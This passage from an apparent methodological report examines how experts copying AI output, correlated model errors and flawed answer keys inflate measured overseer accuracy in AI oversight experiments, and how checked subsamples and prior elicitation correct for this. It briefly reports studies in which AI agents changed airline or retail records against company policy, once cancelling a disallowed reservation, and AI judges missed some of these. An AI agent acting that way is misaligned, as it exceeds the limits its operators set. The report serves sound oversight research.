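Dependence can be much stronger at the same average adoption rate. Suppose the expert consults the AI only on the hardest 30% of items and always accepts its answer. The AI is wrong on 30% of those items and about 9% of the others, so its overall error rate is still 15%. Of the expert's 100 errors, 90 are now copied from the AI. If the overseer behaves as before, q rises from 0.51 to 0.81, although a, b, m and both judges' error rates are unchanged.

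People do seem to defer to AI when they don't know the answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching trial and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggest that successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

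### When the expert uses a different model

An expert who copies a different AI model shares the overseer's errors only when both models are wrong. If the two models have the same error rate, the covariance is the earlier figure multiplied by the correlation between the models' errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates this correlation for ten open-weight models judging 1,133 pairs of AI replies. The average across pairs of models was 0.21. Two models that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher average of 0.39 for a panel of nine models, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on the same 5% or so of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set.

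With correlations of 0.21 and 0.39, the covariance in the example falls from 0.031 to between 0.006 and 0.012, and q falls from 0.51 to between 0.26 and 0.32. Using a different model therefore removes most of the dependence from copying. Two leading models may be nearer the top of these ranges, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. However, all of these correlations depend on reference labels, and mistakes in the labels would make the correlations look larger.

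When a task has several possible labels, different models often give the same wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so polling several models would not have helped an expert much on that test.

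*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory comparison of models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered wrongly on six of 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it consistently across repeated trials, so repeating the question would have given an expert little warning of the error.

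### How often overseers follow a wrong output

In the copying model, b is the difference between the overseer's error rates when the AI is wrong and when it is right. An experiment can measure this difference, but some of it would exist without copying, because items that mislead the AI also tend to be harder for people. The same difference in a comparison group that never saw the AI's output shows how large that part is.

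Jain and colleagues make such a comparison on the 280 sentences where their fact-checking assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdict was wrong on about 40% of them.

| What the workers saw | Workers right when the AI was right | Workers right when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 10 points |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 15 points |
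| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 41 points |

The 45% comes from the workers' overall accuracy of 69.8% in that condition. The other splits imply an unassisted accuracy of 67.4%, which closely matches the 67.3% in the paper's statistical results but not the 69.3% in its chart. If 67.3% is right, evidence improved accuracy by six points instead of four.

Subtracting the ten-point difference among unassisted workers gives a b of about 0.05 for evidence alone and 0.31 for the full output. Evidence alone did not make workers less accurate when the AI was wrong, so Jain and colleagues found no over-reliance in that condition. The difference still grew, because evidence prevented errors mainly on the items where the AI was right. Workers made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remained were on items the AI also got wrong, so an assistant can raise q without causing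 over-reliance.

Practice and bonuses did little to reduce over-reliance. Workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy still did significantly worse when they saw a wrong AI verdict with its reasoning. By a later round, workers from the same pool had become more accurate unaided, but AI output that included verdicts and confidence scores still lowered their accuracy. Showing workers the AI's case for both verdicts removed the over-reliance, but it didn't make them more accurate than workers without help.

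The confirmation-bias experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest a somewhat higher b. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model whose initial answers, recorded beforehand, were correct on three of the four questions. When the model's initial answer was wrong, participants answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when it was correct, a difference of about 45 points.

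That figure includes errors on questions that were hard for both people and the model, and these can't be separated out because there is no matching breakdown for people who never talked to the model. But it understates how often people accepted a wrong answer, because the model supported the correct answer during the conversation in 20 of the 72 cases. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. Showing participants arguments for both options improved their accuracy when the model's initial answer was wrong, but not overall.

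In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which did not improve accuracy (73% with the suggestions, 74% without). On average, the research raised both groups' confidence even in GPT-4's wrong answers.

The spread of scores suggests that many participants made the same mistakes. Among those without the suggestions, the standard deviation was four percentage points. It would have been about six if each participant had an independent 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly. Scores can only be this close together if nearly everyone found some questions much harder than others, most likely the ones GPT-4 got wrong. A separate group of ten people who worked without AI had almost the same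 average accuracy, 73%, which on its own would have suggested that the AI answers made no difference, but the standard deviation in that group was 12 points.

These experiments put b between about 0.05 and 0.45, well below the 0.8 in the worked example. With b at 0.4, the example's q would be 0.35 instead of 0.51. People may rely more on today's stronger assistants, and Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants. But stronger assistants also make fewer mistakes for people to copy. If b rose to 0.9 while m fell to 0.05, the covariance would be 0.013, less than half the original figure.

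### How often experts follow a wrong output

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 raters with teaching experience. The raters first scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, without seeing any AI output. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable after screening.

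The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors, rating their agreement with the AI score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI scores that were close to the reference. They rejected 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

Experts who failed to reject a wrong score usually did not copy it. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the altered items, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted error, which is about 11 ratings, or 3.5% of the total. On items where the AI was about right, 16% of ratings moved helpfully towards its score. The parameter a in the copying model combines the harm from wrong outputs with the benefit from right ones, so these figures suggest that a is at most 0.2. However, the experts had already committed to a score and had been told to verify the AI's score, not copy it. Experts who see AI output before forming a view would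 probably follow it more often.

AI output also entered the answer key because one researcher set the final reference scores after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI judge's commentary. Dong and colleagues disclosed this and also compared the AI judge with the average of the experts' blind ratings, excluding the highest and lowest. They ran the judge on two models, and the table shows how far each version was from the two references.

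| Version of the AI judge | Average error against blind experts | Average error against the adjudicated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, whose commentary the experts saw | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| GPT | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The two versions were equally close to the blind experts. Against the adjudicated scores, the Gemini version looked much better and the GPT version somewhat worse. Some of that advantage may reflect greater accuracy. In a biology video, for example, the Gemini version correctly flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed. The adjudicator also disagreed with the Gemini version's score in 47% of cases. But an overseer who used the Gemini version and was graded against the adjudicated scores would get credit for repeating any judgment the adjudicator had accepted from it, including mistaken ones.

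A larger experiment shows how much AI suggestions can change labels when annotators see them from the start. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to tag quotations from community discussions with themes. Without suggestions, the majority of five workers applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When workers saw the proposals, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. If the suggestions never caused a majority to drop a tag, they led majorities to add about 70% to 80% of the proposed tags they would otherwise have left out.

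GPT-4's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly applied tags, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels were used as the answer key, even though its output had not changed. Taking the majority vote of five workers did little to prevent this, since all five had seen the same suggestions. The task was subjective, though, and some suggestions may have been improvements. Schroeder and colleagues also note that domain experts might be less easily influenced.

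### Undisclosed AI use

Labelers may consult AI without telling anyone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. This figure counts researchers, not workers, and misses undetected use. The paper also cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that 34% of participants on the Prolific platform admitted using them for open-ended questions.

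If 35% of labelers used AI on every item and accepted 80% of its output, a would average 0.28, close to the value in the worked example. As long as items go to labelers at random, the average is all the formula needs. But the estimates concern crowd workers writing text, which is easier to hand over to an AI than a choice between "flawed" and "sound". Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for paid domain experts. They may have more to lose from being caught, but their items are harder and so more tempting to look up. (In the survey itself, nine of the 155 researchers said that they had used generative AI to answer parts of it, although nothing in the instructions forbade this.)

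### Combining copying with shared misconceptions

Adding the copying covariance to the covariance for judges who work separately would count some errors twice, because an overseer who accepts the AI's verdict on an item does not also make an independent mistake on it.

Each judge either adopts the AI's verdict or judges alone, which gives four combinations. If adoption is still random, each combination contributes in proportion to how often it occurs:

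c = ab·m(1 − m) + (1 − a)b·c_EA + a(1 − b)·c_OA + (1 − a)(1 − b)·c_EO.

Here c_EA is the covariance between the AI's errors and those the expert makes alone, c_OA is the same covariance for the overseer, and c_EO is the covariance between the errors the two people make alone. Because of the second term, blinding the expert does not guarantee independence. If the overseer copies an AI that has the same misconceptions as the expert, the overseer and the expert will still share errors.

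Suppose each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.2. Steyvers and colleagues' latent correlation of 0.4 between people and image classifiers implies this value at the running example's error rates. With the earlier adoption rates, the four terms are 0.031, 0.011, 0.002 and 0.004, so the covariance is about 0.047 and q is 0.67. Adding the covariance for separate judges, 0.024, to the covariance from copying would instead give a q of 0.75. If the expert never saw AI output, q would be 0.43.

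The evidence for c_EA, c_OA and c_EO must come from people who worked without AI, as in the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and Zöller and colleagues. A correlation measured among people who had AI help includes the effect of copying from it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the workers' errors correlated with the AI's at about 0.10 without assistance and 0.44 when they saw its full output. An analyst who used 0.44 to represent shared misconceptions and then added a copying term would count copying twice. The 0.10 may be too low for general use because it comes only from sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

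### Adjusting q for the labeling conditions

The next table gives the combined formula's results for several ways of collecting expert labels. The baseline is the blind expert's q of about 0.43. The judges' overall error rates stay at 10% and 20%, the AI's stays at 15%, and b ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. Changes are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| Labeling condition | Assumed a | Change in q | Basis |
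|---|---|---|---|
| Expert blind to AI | 0 | None | Follows from the model, if the blinding works |
| Expert free to use AI, but a different model from the overseer's | 0.1–0.3 | 0 to +0.05 | Data on correlations between models; judgement for a |
| Expert free to use AI, same model | 0.1–0.3 | +0.05 to +0.25 | Judgement, guided by data on crowd workers |
| Expert judges first, then sees the same output | 0.05–0.2 | 0 to +0.15 | Data from 12 experts, converted from a rating scale |
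| Expert sees the same output before judging | 0.3–0.45 | +0.1 to +0.35 | Judgement, guided by data on overseers |
| Expert corrects an AI draft | about 0.6 | +0.25 to +0.45 | Judgement, guided by data on crowd workers |

Using a different model adds almost nothing because the expert's own errors already correlate with the assistant's about as strongly as another model's would. For an expert correcting a draft, a cannot go much above 0.6 in this example, because copied mistakes alone would exceed the expert's 10% error rate if the expert adopted more than two thirds of the AI's outputs. Both rows for experts who are free to use AI assume they consult it at random, so the change could be larger if they use the same model mainly on hard items.

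Some projects combine blind labeling with AI in a way the table doesn't cover. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see a model's output only after making their first judgement, and an expert then re-labels a subset of items chosen mainly for disagreement. If such a review corrected every disagreement, the only errors left in the key would be those the annotator and the model shared.

An overseer who relies on the same model would repeat most of those errors. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and the blind labels are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 15%, independently. Both are wrong on 1.5% of items, so that is the reviewed key's error rate. An overseer who behaves as in the worked example would repeat 88% of the key's errors (q = 0.88), but this has little effect on measured accuracy because the key has so few errors. Agreement with the reviewed key would overstate the overseer's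 accuracy by about one percentage point, while agreement with the original blind labels, with q at 0.2, would understate it by six.

Analysts often do not know whether the experts used AI. In that case, the lower end of the range for q should stay at 0.2, because the experts may not have used it, but the upper end should rise from 0.8 to perhaps 0.95. With 84% agreement and a 10% expert error rate, this lowers the bottom of the range for the overseer's accuracy from 78% to 75%.

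## Measuring shared errors on a checked subsample

Evidence from other studies supports only a wide range for q. An analyst can narrow the range by establishing the true labels of some items, called the *checked subsample*, with a method more reliable than ordinary expert labeling. Like the audits of answer keys discussed earlier, the subsample can reveal shared errors only if it includes items on which the expert and the overseer agreed.

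### Why rechecking disagreements is not enough

One of the two judges must be wrong on each disagreement, so disagreements are a natural place to start, but rechecking them measures only the difference between the judges' accuracies, not the level of either. In the running example, a perfect recheck of the 160 disagreements would find the expert wrong on 30 and the overseer wrong on 130, so the overseer's accuracy is ten points lower. The expert's accuracy is 0.97 − s and the overseer's is 0.87 − s, where s is the share of all items on which both are wrong. The 70 shared errors (s = 0.07) are among the 840 agreements, which nobody has rechecked.

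The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the practice of resolving only the disagreements *discrepant resolution*, and advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from this practice, even with a perfect resolver. It says the results can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. That limit applies to differences in sensitivity and specificity, because their denominators depend on how many of the agreed items are flawed, which is unknown. The difference in overall accuracy can still be calculated, because its denominator is the total number of items.

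The estimate can get worse if the team uses the rechecks to correct the answer key. Replacing the expert's 30 wrong labels raises the overseer's score from 84% to 87%, but the true figure is 80%. Such a correction can never lower the score, because disagreements resolved in the overseer's favor become matches and the others remain disagreements.

In general, the corrected score is too high by eq, the share of items on which both are wrong. The uncorrected agreement rate is off by e(2q − 1), which is smaller in absolute value when q is between 1/3 and 1. Correcting the key therefore moves the estimate further from the truth across most of the plausible range for q.

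Researchers still use this method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two laboratory tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, the researchers ran a third test only on samples where the first two disagreed, then scored both tests against the two-out-of-three result. Samples that both tests got wrong were not retested, so the wrong result stood. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* follows a safer practice, in which the researchers also retested disagreements but reported the results separately and left the main comparison unchanged.

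The same gap appears when experts check one another. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three senior intensive care specialists diagnosed each case without seeing the AI's output. If all three agreed, their diagnosis became the gold standard. Only disputed cases went to a wider panel, so any wrong diagnosis that all three shared stayed in the gold standard.

In *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, Zhao and Liu (2025) sent three experts 266 cases in which AI models had disagreed with the original human coding of interviews. The experts backed the AI majority in 87.6% of them. This is good evidence that the AI was right more often than the coders when they disagreed, but it doesn't cover codes that both got wrong. In a separate audit of 242 codes that the workflow had accepted automatically,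 experts overturned fewer than 5%. That audit is closer to what an analyst needs because it checked codes that the workflow had not flagged. However, the workflow chose those codes because the models were confident and agreed with each other, whether or not the human coder also agreed.

### Sampling from the agreements

The FDA recommends checking either a random subset of all items, or every disagreement plus a random sample of the agreements. For the second option, the analyst sorts the items into the four cells of the original table (both flag, both pass, only the expert flags, only the overseer flags). They then draw items at random from each cell and weight each checked item by the number of items it represents.

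If a team checks all 160 disagreements in the running example and 200 of the 840 agreements, 100 from each of the two agreement cells, it should find about 17 shared errors. Each checked agreement represents 4.2 items, so these 17 correspond to about 70 in the full set. With the 30 expert errors found among the disagreements, q is 70/100, or 0.7. Without this weighting, the team would underestimate q as 17/47, or 0.36. Medical statisticians call this problem *verification bias*, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* describes adjusting for it as imperative when the truth is known for only some samples.

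About 8.3% of the 200 checked agreements will be shared errors, with a standard error of √(0.083 × 0.917 / 200), or 2.0 percentage points. Agreements make up 84% of all items, so the standard error of the overall shared-error rate, s, is 0.84 × 2.0, or about 1.6 points. The overseer's accuracy is 0.87 − s, so it has the same standard error and a 95% interval of about 77% to 83%. The prior range for q was 78% to 90%. With only 50 checked agreements, the team would find about four shared errors, and the standard error of the overall rate would be 3.3 points. The interval would then be about as wide as the prior range.

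A simple random sample needs no weights. Among 300 items drawn from the whole set, the expert would be wrong on about 30 and the overseer would repeat about 21 of those errors. The standard error of q is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 0.08.

The 1.6 points cover only the uncertainty from checking some of the agreements. If the 1,000 items represent a larger supply, the number of errors they contain also varies by chance. The next table includes both.

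| Items checked | Standard error of the overseer's accuracy | Standard error of q |
|---|---|---|
| 160 disagreements and 200 agreements | 1.9 points | 0.06 |
| 160 disagreements and 140 agreements | 2.2 points | 0.07 |
| 300 at random, weighted by cell | 1.9 points | 0.08 |
| All 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.05 |

Concentrating the same 300 checks on disagreements gives a better estimate of q but a worse estimate of the overseer's accuracy. The disagreements contain the errors that only the expert made, which matter for q, but most of the uncertainty about the overseer's accuracy comes from the agreements. A team that cares only about the overseer's accuracy should devote roughly four fifths of its checks to agreements, even though most of those checks will confirm what both judges said.

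The 100 checks in each agreement cell also give separate estimates of q for flawed and sound items, each with a standard error of about 0.09.

Rare flaws are much harder to study this way. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 items are flawed, the expert misses ten of them and the overseer repeats seven of those misses. If both judges pass about 690 items, a random sample of 200 of those items will contain two shared misses on average, but about 9% of such samples will contain none. So a sample with no shared misses would not rule out a q of 0.7.

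It helps to sample more heavily where hidden flaws are more likely, such as among items that either judge passed with low confidence. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* for validating automated tools that search AI logs for particular behavior. They recommend sampling across outcomes and levels of uncertainty, and reviewing both flagged and unflagged logs. For the weighting to work, every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

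### Adding checked items to a latent class model

An analyst can also combine checked and unchecked items in one latent class model. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, credit this approach to Albert and Dodd. They evaluated it by simulating five imperfect tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In the simulations, a perfect test gave the true status of none, 20% or 50% of the subjects.

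The hardest case had 250 subjects, of whom 8% were infected, and a hidden factor that made the tests' errors dependent. With no checked subjects, estimates of sensitivity were off by as much as 40 percentage points on average. Checking 20% of subjects reduced the largest bias to about 10 points, and with 1,000 subjects the remaining bias could be negligible. Some bias is unsurprising with 250 subjects, because only 20 would be infected and a 20% sample would include about four of them.

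Choosing the wrong form of dependence did much less harm than having no checked subjects. This is encouraging for an analyst who can't tell a shared misconception from ordinary difficulty.

Zhang and Martinez (2025) reached a similar but more limited conclusion in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. They then fitted a latent class model that allows for correlation between repeated judgements, and gave it the human labels for 10% of the items.

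In the 35 settings where the AI judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3. In the seven settings where it did not, the error fell from 27 points to 4. But the labels did not help the model rank individual answers. In the same 35 settings, the chance that it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one fell from 81% to 75%.

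The size of the improvement is misleading, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge. They chose the labelled items so that their share of correct answers nearly matched that of the whole set, which an analyst could not do without already knowing the truth. In three settings where the AI judge could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, labelling five to seven items cut the error from 29 points to 3. A random sample of six items would have a standard error of nearly 20 points on its own. Their simulation with randomly chosen labels showed the same general pattern, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. They also treated the human labels as true without auditing them, although they noticed that some were hard to adjudicate.

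For an oversight experiment, the finding supports using a small checked subsample to estimate the overseer's overall accuracy, but not to identify which unchecked agreements are wrong.

### Where better truth can come from

The precision calculations assume that the checks are right. If the checkers held the misconception behind half of the 70 shared errors, they would find only 35 and estimate the overseer's accuracy at 83.5% and q at 0.54. Wrongly overturning correct agreements would also distort the estimates, even at a low rate, because there are 770 of them. Overturning 2% would add about 15 false shared errors and lower the overseer's estimated accuracy by 1.5 points.

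Asking the same judge again does not solve the problem. The FDA warns that repeating either of the original tests provides no useful information about performance. Zhang and Martinez found that on the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, ten judgements from one model were only as informative as one or two independent judgements. A human expert who looks again may catch a careless mistake, but would probably repeat one caused by a misconception.

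Formal or executable checks, such as running code, verifying a proof by machine or inspecting a database record, can reveal errors that convince every reader. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handled airline and retail requests. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent had changed a record against company policy. All 11 were caught by a simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred. An AI judge that read the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of the episodes, and a stronger judge passed 6. In one episode, the agent politely cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

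Such a check cannot reveal an error in its own specification, so if the expert who writes a test shares the overseer's misconception, the wrong answer will pass. A check can also be too narrow. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) on airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to records violated policy even though the final database matched the answer key. Many items cannot be executed, so a value of q measured on code may not apply to items such as advice about a contract.

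**Later outcomes.** The FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard. The equivalent for a scientific claim is an experiment that tests it after both judges have given their verdicts. The result does not depend on what either judge learned or which AI model they consulted, so it can expose a misconception that a whole field holds. The experiment may take years, and a sound proposal can fail for unrelated reasons. If people mostly test the ideas that the judges passed, shared false flags would stay hidden, so the team would need to also test a random sample of rejected items.

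A researcher can plant known flaws in sound answers, then have the expert and the overseer judge the answers separately without knowing which were altered. If the expert misses 30 of 300 planted flaws, the share of those 30 that the overseer also misses estimates q with a standard error of about 0.08. Because the flaws are known, no panel has to decide who was right. This method works well for shared oversights, such as a changed number deep in a calculation, and it is useful when natural flaws are scarce. Dubois and colleagues similarly suggest synthetic data when some categories are rare.

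Researchers cannot plant a misconception that they hold themselves. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In the earlier trap example, q was 0.63 because 8% of the items misled both judges. If planted flaws included no such traps, q would be only 0.14. The bias could also go the other way if the researcher made every flaw unusually subtle. Planted errors are not always easy to catch, since experts in the *EduPanel* experiment rejected fewer than half of them. Researchers can check for either bias by comparing the expert's miss rate on planted flaws with the miss rate on natural flaws in the random sample. Similar rates would make the planted result more credible but would not prove that the two kinds of flaw mislead people for the same reasons.

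Planted flaws also provide no information about false flags, and they change the mix of items. The FDA advises caution about pooling results from samples enriched with known cases, so an analyst should report q for planted flaws separately.

A panel of experts may be the only option for material that nobody can execute or test, but adding experts is an expensive way to get a better answer key. According to *As if sand were stone*, it takes about ten raters who are each right 81% of the time to produce a key that is 95% accurate by majority vote, and even that estimate is optimistic.

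A better use of a panel is to require each member to give a reason that someone else can check, such as a source, a derivation or a counterexample. This should expose careless errors and answers copied from an AI without verification. It can also expose misconceptions that a careful literature search would correct, but not those that the literature shares. People trained in a different tradition from the original expert are more likely to question what that expert took for granted.

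Panel members should see the cases where the two judges agreed and the cases where they disagreed mixed in random order, because members who know that both judges agreed may defer to them. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters blind to the automated tool's output and to the results the researcher expects. In an oversight experiment, panel members should also not see the assistant's answer, at least until they have recorded their own.

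A team can combine these methods by running executable checks wherever possible and using a panel for the rest, but it should choose the items before it knows which method will apply. If it checks only items that are easy to verify, it will measure how often judges share errors on those items alone.

### Randomly withholding AI help from experts

A checked subsample shows how often errors are shared but not why. To find out how many come from copying the same AI output, a team can randomly decide for each item whether the expert may use the AI. The overseer works the same way throughout, and the team checks a random sample from both groups.

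Random assignment gives the two groups the same expected mix of hard items, shared misconceptions and AI mistakes. Only the expert's access to AI differs, so if the judges share more errors in the group with access, that access is the likely cause. Comparing experts who choose to use AI with those who don't would be less informative, because experts may consult it mainly on items that mislead everyone.

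In the copying example from the previous section, q was 0.67 when the expert adopted 30% of the same AI's outputs and 0.43 when the expert saw none. If each group had 1,000 items, and we checked all the disagreements and 200 of the agreements in each, the standard error of the difference in q would be about 0.10. A gap of 0.24 would probably be detectable, but one of 0.1 would not. The 0.43 includes errors shared for reasons other than the expert's copying, and withholding AI help does not remove those.

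Access to AI may also make experts more accurate, which complicates the comparison. Suppose it lowers the expert's error rate from 10% to 6% without changing the error covariance of 0.023. Then q rises from 0.43 to 0.58, although the share of all items on which both judges err falls from 4.3% to 3.5%. A higher q alone therefore does not prove that copying added shared errors, so the analyst should also compare the covariance and the share of items on which both judges err.

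Agreement rates can give an early sign of shared errors with little effort, because measuring them doesn't require more reliable labels. If the experts and overseers keep their error rates of 10% and 20%, a rise in q from 0.43 to 0.67 increases their agreement from 78.6% to 83.4%. The analyst would still need the checked subsample to confirm that the extra agreement came from shared errors.

It is best to give each expert AI access on some items and not others, so that differences between experts do not affect the comparison. The blind condition also has to be enforced, because if experts secretly use AI on a quarter of the items meant to be blind, the difference between the groups will shrink by roughly a quarter and the experiment will understate copying. Jain et al. and Schroeder et al. ran comparable tests of AI help, but with crowd workers rather than the experts who supply the answer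 key.

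## Eliciting the prior, fitting the model and reporting the result

Teams often have to plan or report an oversight experiment before they have checked many expert errors, so the analysis depends on a prior for q. The steps below start with a question people can answer and end with a range for the overseer's accuracy. They use the running example, with 84% agreement and an expert who is wrong on 10% of items.

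### Asking for q as a count

The basic question is, "Of 100 items that this expert gets wrong, how many would the overseer also get wrong?" Before answering, respondents need to know what the items are, how the expert labels them, which assistant the overseer has and whether the expert could have used it too. They then give a best estimate and a range, and they should be surprised if the true number fell outside that range.

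This question asks for a conditional probability, which people find hard to judge. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments on six ways of asking how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation produced the most accurate answers, and participants found it easier than the alternatives. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review by Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), reports that conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for mathematical consistency. Asking how likely two things were to happen together was the least accurate method.

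Even so, asking for the correlation between two judges' errors is probably a mistake. The participants were MBA students judging pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and its index. Few people have a comparable feel for the correlation between two sets of errors. In the running example it cannot exceed 0.67, so an answer of "about 0.7" would be impossible. Werner and colleagues call the evidence for direct questions a signal rather than a strong conclusion, because most tests used simple examples. They also describe a comparison of methods on air pollution data with 14 statistically trained experts. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but estimating conditional probabilities was more accurate on average.

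Wording the question as a count should help, because people solve more problems about conditional probabilities when the numbers are counts, such as "8 out of 10 patients". Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that counts raised the success rate from 4% to 24% in the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2016), *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, so about three quarters of people still got the wrong answer. In a survey of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* found that the benefit went mainly to those who were good with numbers. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that counts did worse than probabilities when the data described one sample size and the question asked about another, so if respondents see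 results from earlier studies, the analyst should convert those to "out of 100 expert errors" as well. All these experiments tested how people calculate from numbers they have been given, which is easier than estimating q from experience.

A common mistake is to answer the reverse question of what share of the overseer's errors the expert repeats. In the running example, that share is 35%, not 70%. The analyst can catch this mistake by asking both questions and having the respondent fill in a two-by-two table for 1,000 items. Both answers must give the same number of shared errors. If the expert makes 100 errors and the overseer 200, they do, because 70% of 100 and 35% of 200 are both 70. Werner and colleagues cite work by Moskowitz and Sarin in which a table of joint probabilities greatly improved people's conditional judgements.

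Asking in more than one way also helps, as Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. A useful second method for q is to break the expert's errors down by cause. A respondent might think that 30 of the 100 errors are careless slips, 40 come from misconceptions and 30 are copied from the assistant that the overseer also uses. If the overseer would repeat 7 of the slips, 36 of the misconceptions and 27 of the copied answers, q is 0.70. A large gap between this figure and the respondent's first answer is worth discussing before averaging the two.

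Verbal labels such as "moderate dependence" are easier to give, and Werner and colleagues report that a seven-point verbal scale performed well in experiments. But someone has to assign numbers to the labels. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have done this since 1983 with THERP, a method that estimates how likely an operator is to fail at one task after failing at the previous one. If d is the error rate without any dependence, THERP sets the error rate after a previous failure at d + a(1 − d), where a is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete.

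With the overseer's error rate of 20%, those labels give q values of 0.24, 0.31, 0.60 and 1. No label gives a value between 0.31 and 0.60, where much of the evidence on people and AI models lies. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the percentages never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them, but the field has used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, each based on only one or two joint failures. An analyst who uses verbal labels should record the source of the numbers behind them, so that a later team knows what to replace.

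### Choosing whom to ask

Domain experts, the obvious people to ask, are poorly placed to estimate how often their own field is wrong, because they do not count their own misconceptions as errors. If asked to imagine 100 expert mistakes, they will mostly think of slips and gaps in knowledge. An overseer is less likely to repeat these than a misconception, so the experts' estimates of q will be too low.

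Experts can report how often accepted answers in their field have changed. An analyst could ask how many claims in a standard textbook from 20 years ago turned out to be wrong, and whether an outsider with a search engine would have caught them at the time. That record won't reveal current misconceptions, but it makes it harder to assume there are none.

People other than the domain experts can inform different parts of the prior. Teachers know which wrong beliefs survive training, and specialists in neighbouring fields may dispute what the experts take for granted. People who have audited answer keys have seen real expert errors. People who have watched overseers work know how often overseers accept the assistant's verdict, which domain experts may not know.

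In one study that Werner and colleagues describe, the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging how quantities were related. The analyst can therefore test respondents on dependence directly, using questions whose answers are already known, such as how often a language model missed the diagnoses that physicians missed. Someone who answers 10% when the measured rate is 50% to 70% should probably have less influence on the prior.

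The developers of an oversight protocol have a reason to prefer a low value of q, because with 84% agreement, every reduction of 0.1 in q raises the overseer's estimated accuracy by two percentage points. The systematic review *Expert opinion in decision-making* (Uttley, Falzon and Latimer, 2026) warns that research often uses expert opinion without consistent or transparent methods, which leaves it open to conflicts of interest. The developers can explain how the protocol works, but other people should supply the estimates of q.

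### Combining the answers

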